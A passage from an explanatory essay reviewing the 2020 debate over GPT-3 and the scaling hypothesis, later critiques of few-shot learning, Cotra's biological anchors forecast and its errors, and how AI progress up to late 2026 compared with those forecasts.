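Gwern compared this with the step from GPT-2, whose loss the essay gives as about 3.3, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss. This is a mistake, because 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, and the formula uses natural logarithms. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. The two models were also tested on different texts. The correction helps Gwern's case, because if a fall of a quarter brought all of GPT-3's new abilities, a further fall of 28% looks more promising than it would if they had required a fall of half.

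Gwern explained why lower loss should mean more intelligence by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. Loss is measured here in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling lowers it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and somewhere below that the model can sound human for a few sentences. The figure for people is about 0.7 bits.

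The remaining errors are rare, but avoiding them requires understanding. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Guessing between "he" and "she" adds one bit of prediction error, or about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Keeping track over several paragraphs of whether someone is alive reduces the average error even less. So a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to get all such things right, and Gwern asked how anyone could then deny that it understood them.

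Gwern had never found this argument fully convincing, and the essay gives good reasons for doubt. The useful signal might be so faint that learning from it would take more text than exists. A model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or its design might have some built-in limit. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that these obstacles had not appeared so far. But the formula predicts only loss. Gwern answers "I don't know" to the question of what abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and adds that nobody else knows either, as far as Gwern is aware.

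Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train and thought that $10–100 million would pay for models with trillions of parameters, so cost did not look like an obstacle. But Gwern doubted that many organisations would try, because so few researchers believed in scaling. In Gwern's account, DeepMind held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before scaling it up.

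### Memorising or adapting

The essay also explains how prediction could produce general skills. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so memorising is easier at first. But GPT-3's training text contains far too many sums to store, and eventually the procedure takes less space. Gwern suggested that the same pressure, applied across many slightly different tasks, leads to a general ability to learn from examples. If so, GPT-3 had the broad ability that nostalgebraist doubted, but Gwern did not test this.

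A paper in issue #104 of the Alignment Newsletter tested a related idea on much smaller systems. Mingzhang Yin and colleagues studied meta-learning systems that memorise their training tasks instead of learning to adapt. In their example, a system must judge how far a pictured object has turned from its standard position. If it trains on few objects, it can memorise each one's standard position and ignore the examples that come with a task, but then it fails on new objects. The team penalised the amount of information stored in the parameters. Memorising every task requires storing more information than working out each task from its examples, so the penalty pushes training towards adapting. It improved results on several small tasks.

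The paper reminded Asya Bergal, who summarised it, of an argument that pressure towards compact solutions could produce mesa-optimizers. A program that searches for good actions might take up less space than a list of rules for every situation. Bergal called the paper "very weak evidence" that this could happen, which seems about right. The paper shows that such pressure can favour adapting over memorising, but a system can adapt to a new task without searching for ways to reach a goal.

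### Forecasts

Shah's planned opinion on GPT-3 gives no date for transformative AI or any other milestone. The closest thing to a forecast came soon afterwards, in issue #105, where Shah discussed a talk by Bergal on reasons to think human-level AI is not close. Bergal had asked whether the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years could be below 5%. Expert surveys usually gave a higher figure, but the answers varied greatly with the question's wording. Spending on computation had been growing so fast that its growth would soon have to slow, which might slow progress too.

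Shah did not find a figure below 5% very plausible, and cited GPT-3 as the latest sign that more complex and varied tasks bring networks closer to general reasoning. Shah also argued that claims that neural networks can never do something are almost always false, because recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation. A reader shared the intuition but objected that this isn't true of a network with finite memory. Shah's point was that nobody could rule out AGI coming soon without a careful estimate of how much computation it would need and how much would be available, though Shah was not predicting that it would.

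The same issue highlighted a forecast that did not involve GPT-3 at all. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to estimates of the world's total economic output since 10,000 BCE. Output has not grown exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. The larger the economy became, the faster it doubled, and a curve with that property reaches infinity at a definite date. In Roodman's best fit the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. His figures imply roughly this:

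output ≈ $30.7 quadrillion × (years left before 2047)^(−1.79)

For 2019, with 28 years left, that gives about $79 trillion, close to the actual $74 trillion. For 2037 it gives about $500 trillion.

Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, and the model has clear weaknesses. Growth in the 19th century was much faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. Roodman recalled that a 1960 paper had used the same kind of curve, apparently as a joke, to predict an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026. Joseph, who summarised the work for the newsletter, noted that an exponential curve fits the past 70 years quite well and wasn't sure which trend to trust. Shah concluded that explosive growth was plausible, "despite how crazy it initially sounds". But the model does not include AI, so it cannot be used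 to judge whether GPT-3 brought such an explosion any closer.

Readers replying to nostalgebraist's critique reported the most explicit changes of mind. One had thought that language models could probably keep scaling, but had suspected that some unknown catch would stop them. This reader's confidence in scaling rose from perhaps 60% to 90%, and their estimate of the chance of being within five years of "some sort of transformative AI" rose from about 20% to 30%. Another had repeatedly tried and failed to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic. After GPT-3 succeeded, this reader raised their estimate that current techniques would scale to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%. They also expected a model 10 to 100 times larger to handle calculus and trigonometry after a few examples.

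Converting the percentages to odds shows how strongly each reader took GPT-3 as evidence:

| Claim | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models can keep scaling | 60% | 90% | 6 |
| Transformative AI within five years | 20% | 30% | 1.7 |
| Current techniques scale to superintelligence | under 30% | over 60% | more than 3.5 |

The first reader treated GPT-3 as strong evidence about scaling but only modest evidence about timelines. These views are consistent, because models could keep improving for years without transforming anything. The second reader's jump is harder to justify from arithmetic alone, since a model can learn to add without being on the way to superintelligence. Neither reader explained where the starting figures came from. The thread also contains a much lower estimate, about a 10% chance that merely enlarging existing designs would produce AGI.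 Nostalgebraist thought language models of this type could contribute to AGI only if people found better ways than few-shot prompts to draw on what the models had learned.

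## Later tests of the June 2020 conclusions

A year after the GPT-3 report, the newsletter qualified its account of few-shot learning. Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, highlighted a paper arguing that researchers had used far more than a few examples.

### The hidden examples behind a prompt

A few-shot prompt contains only a handful of solved examples, but researchers often choose its wording by testing several versions on a validation set, a separate collection of labelled examples. The resulting score fairly measures how well the chosen prompt works, but it overstates what someone with only five examples could achieve, because that person would have no reliable way to find the prompt.

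In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call the usual practice "tuned" few-shot learning and cite the GPT-3 paper as an example. In "true" few-shot learning, every choice, including the choice of prompt, must be made using only the few examples. They argue that tuned results should be compared with those of systems trained on all the labelled data, including the validation set.

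To measure the difference, they used LAMA-UHN, a version of the LAMA test of factual recall that leaves out questions that give away the answer, such as which company created the Apple Watch. LAMA covers 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, and they had about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. Nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, answered the questions with five solved examples in the prompt.

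The team tried two ways of choosing a prompt from those five examples alone. Cross-validation puts four of them in the prompt, measures the probability the model gives the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. Minimum description length feeds in the examples one at a time and averages the loss on each new answer. Since the order of examples also affects a model's answers, the team averaged over all 120 orders.

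Each method recovered only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Shah put that gap at 5–6 percentage points and concluded that typical few-shot results on LAMA-UHN were about 3 to 5 points too high. Shah's estimate of the gap is probably a little low. Perez and colleagues report that the chosen prompts fell 5–7 points short of the best, and if that is 60–80% of the gap, the gap must be at least 6 points.

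The methods were also unreliable. On the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for choosing at random. On models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the prompt it picked beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. One time in twenty, the largest model did 40% worse with the chosen prompt than with an average one.

An inflation of 3 to 5 points would matter for a narrow win, such as GPT-3's three-point lead over the earlier TriviaQA record, if it carried over to that benchmark. It is far too small to explain the 59 points GPT-3 gained from examples when removing stray symbols from words. Researchers also tune training settings. In a separate experiment with ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes on a few examples, choosing these settings without a validation set lowered performance by 2–10% across eight tasks.

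### What the examples contribute

If a prompt's wording matters so much, the examples may partly be another way of telling the model what to do. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021), the blogger who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, described an experiment on this by janus, another pseudonymous writer.

GPT-3's translation scores had risen with the number of examples. While trying to reproduce this for French to English, janus noticed that in many of the failures without examples, the model produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. An average score doesn't show this, because a model that translates every sentence somewhat badly can get the same average as one that translates most of them well and ignores the rest. So janus tested whether examples improved the translations or just made the model attempt more of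 them. The results supported the second explanation.

With a clear enough prompt, further examples made no difference. A single example could even do harm, because the model sometimes treated its content as relevant to the new sentence. (Something similar may explain why one example lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA.)

janus also compared prompts that stated the task with control prompts that gave no information about it. Larger models got a larger share of their few-shot performance from the statement alone, and a smaller share from the examples. This weakens one of Shah's reasons for thinking that larger models reason more generally, which was that examples help them more. They may simply be better at working out what the prompt's author wants.

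Translation is a favourable case for this explanation, and examples may do more on less familiar tasks such as unscrambling words.

Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar distinction in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She pointed out that a bilingual person who saw two translated sentences would know at once what to do next, so a model that does the same has learned very little. She had not yet seen a language model learn, over many rounds of instruction, a skill it definitely lacked before. Her example of good evidence was a system that trains on several video games and then learns to play a new one decently within a few hours.

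Few-shot scores can also understate what a model knows. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Nostalgebraist thought either GPT-3 knew far more than its prompts could draw out, or the extra size had helped remarkably little. To find out which, researchers would have to train something to extract the answers.

One such method appeared in Shah's issue #152. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers. Brian Lester and colleagues left the model's parameters alone and used gradient descent to adjust the numbers for a set of invented words at the start of the prompt. This beat handwritten prompts, and at about 10 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, it matched fine-tuning the whole model. So the model already had the ability, and ordinary prompts were a poor way to bring it out. But the method needs a large labelled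 dataset, so it is stronger evidence that GPT-3 knew a lot than that it learned quickly.

### Sudden jumps and how to score them

In the same 2021 draft, nostalgebraist argued that language models improve gradually at everything, with GPT-3's arithmetic the only known exception. That November, nostalgebraist added a note withdrawing some of this claim. Preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, included two tasks on which performance improved smoothly with model size and two on which it improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

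Some of the suddenness could come from the scoring, which gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then:

chance of a fully correct *n*-digit answer = *pⁿ*

A steady rise in *p* therefore looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. The formula also works backwards, to give a rough idea of how GPT-3's arithmetic would have looked with credit for each digit. The figures below are for 50 examples, and treat the answers as having the same number of digits as the numbers being added:

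| Problem and model sizes | Exact answers | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums, 6.7 to 13 billion | 12% → 56% | 34% → 74% |
| Three-digit sums, 13 to 175 billion | 8% → 80% | 44% → 93% |

The jump shrinks from 72 points to 49 for three-digit sums, but hardly changes for two-digit ones. These are only estimates, because they treat errors as independent when one missed carry can spoil the next digit. Still, they suggest that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated the jumps but didn't create them. Arithmetic improved smoothly when measured by the loss on the correct answer, as in OpenAI's scaling research of October 2020. The exact score matters more to someone who wants to use the answers, while the loss is more useful for predicting when an ability will appear.

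### General ability and goals

Shah argued, in discussing inner alignment, that ordinary training might produce general abilities nobody had designed. By 2026 AI systems had far broader abilities than GPT-3, but they are not simply stronger evidence for that claim, because they were trained differently. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, while its successors also went through reinforcement learning on tasks. If one of them pursues a goal over many steps, it is doing what its training rewarded.

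Capable systems may also search because their designers built the search in. Cotra discusses EfficientZero, which learned how a video game behaves and used that knowledge to search through possible moves. Its designers wrote the search, so EfficientZero is not evidence that training produces mesa-optimizers. Cotra expected the first transformative AI systems to combine learned networks with added components like this search, as the Go program AlphaGo did.

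Poor answers are hard to interpret too. A model trained on text by thousands of people has to predict their mistakes as well as their knowledge. Nostalgebraist thought that much of the skill in language modelling was working out which abilities not to display. A wrong answer may therefore come from a model doing what its training rewarded, which would be a failure of the training goal and not of inner alignment. Test scores can't separate these cases, so researchers would have to identify the computation that produced the answer.

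### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Cotra used the argument about scaling to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The newsletter covered her draft report in Shah (2020), *[AN #121]: Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors*.

The forecast estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford that much. No one knew how much it would take, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, called anchors. Some started from the computing power of the human brain, and one was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

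Estimates based on the brain also depended on the "effective horizon length", or how long a system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a research project might get it only after weeks, so each round of feedback takes far more compute.

For the second quantity, Cotra projected three trends: spending, the price of computation, and improvements in algorithms, which let the same computation achieve more. Their product is the growth in "effective" computation. In simplified form:

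years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

In 2020 Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, and her median date was about 2050. By August 2022 she had raised the chance to 35% and moved the median to 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system could be transformative. She had originally imagined one that could do almost all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the faster progress would soon produce the remaining capabilities. Such a system might also not need to learn new skills efficiently. In addition, she had underestimated by a factor of nearly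 ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

The largest error in Cotra's forecast turned out to be its estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports John Crox's comparison of the forecast's assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Her figures for spending and prices were close, but she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

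If the gap was a factor of 10¹², roughly the scale involved, growth of 3.6 times a year from 2020 would close it in about 22 years, in 2042. Growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 12 years, in 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033. Crox got similar results with Tom Davidson's fuller 2023 revision of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The newer data moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

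Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. But matching the 2012 system was an easy task by then, and progress on harder tasks was faster. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

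One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that this gave too much weight to a single mistake. Cotra's 2022 revision also shortened her forecast through about five other changes, so the reader argued that a reasonable person could have reached an earlier date in 2020 without knowing how fast algorithms would improve. This seems right. Several inputs were uncertain enough to move the forecast by a decade, so it looks less like a sound calculation with one wrong number.

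### The record up to 2026

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Most of the tasks involve software. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

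The exact length of the horizon is less reliable than the trend. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that looked much too low, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The newest model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

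Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the previous 18 months of predictions and found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September.

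The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2020, a LessWrong reader impressed by GPT-3's arithmetic expected a model 10 to 100 times larger to be able to do calculus. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

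Forecasts over shorter periods look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated performance by 20 points. Some people had also expected too much progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but AI didn't reach it by then.

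The economy has changed much less than the benchmarks. Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment, as most forecasters had expected. This doesn't discredit the LessWrong reader who in 2020 gave a 30% chance of transformative AI within five years, because that forecast also gave a 70% chance that it would take longer. Shah's more cautious claim, that the chance of AGI within 20 years was hard to put below 5%, has held up well so far, though the 20 years run until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed testing GPT-3 on made-up arithmetic, now forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

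Cotra's lower bar, AI that speeds up AI research, is also the closest to being met. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra had in mind an acceleration of many times, so a doubling falls short. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

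### Larger models and better training

Not all of these results support the scaling hypothesis of 2020, which was mainly about training larger networks on more data. Todd names four sources of progress: pretraining, the kind of next-word training that produced GPT-3; reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining; test-time compute, which lets a model work on a problem for longer before answering; and agent scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

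Pretraining also changed after GPT-3, which was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow in proportion to parameters, and a commenter on Cotra's update put the best ratio at about 30 tokens per parameter. By that standard, GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and smaller models trained on more data could achieve some of the gains people had credited to size.

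In the figures behind the corrected forecast, training computation increased about 3.6-fold each year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient at using it. Measured in orders of magnitude, computation supplied roughly 54% of the combined growth and algorithms 46%. This division understates the contribution of newer methods if they also produce abilities that more pretraining would not. Astral Codex Ten notes that time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when test-time compute arrived. But Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in 2025, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

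This makes it difficult to score nostalgebraist's forecast of 2021, which said that larger language models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. As a prediction about AI it failed badly, most obviously in mathematics. As a prediction about size alone it never got a clean test, because developers added the other methods before anyone had pushed pretraining to its limit. (Nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the draft even when publishing it.)

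The pattern of success suggests that the later methods mattered a great deal. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and AI has improved most in coding and mathematics. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If varied text alone had taught these systems to reason, this gap between problems with and without checkable answers would be less likely.
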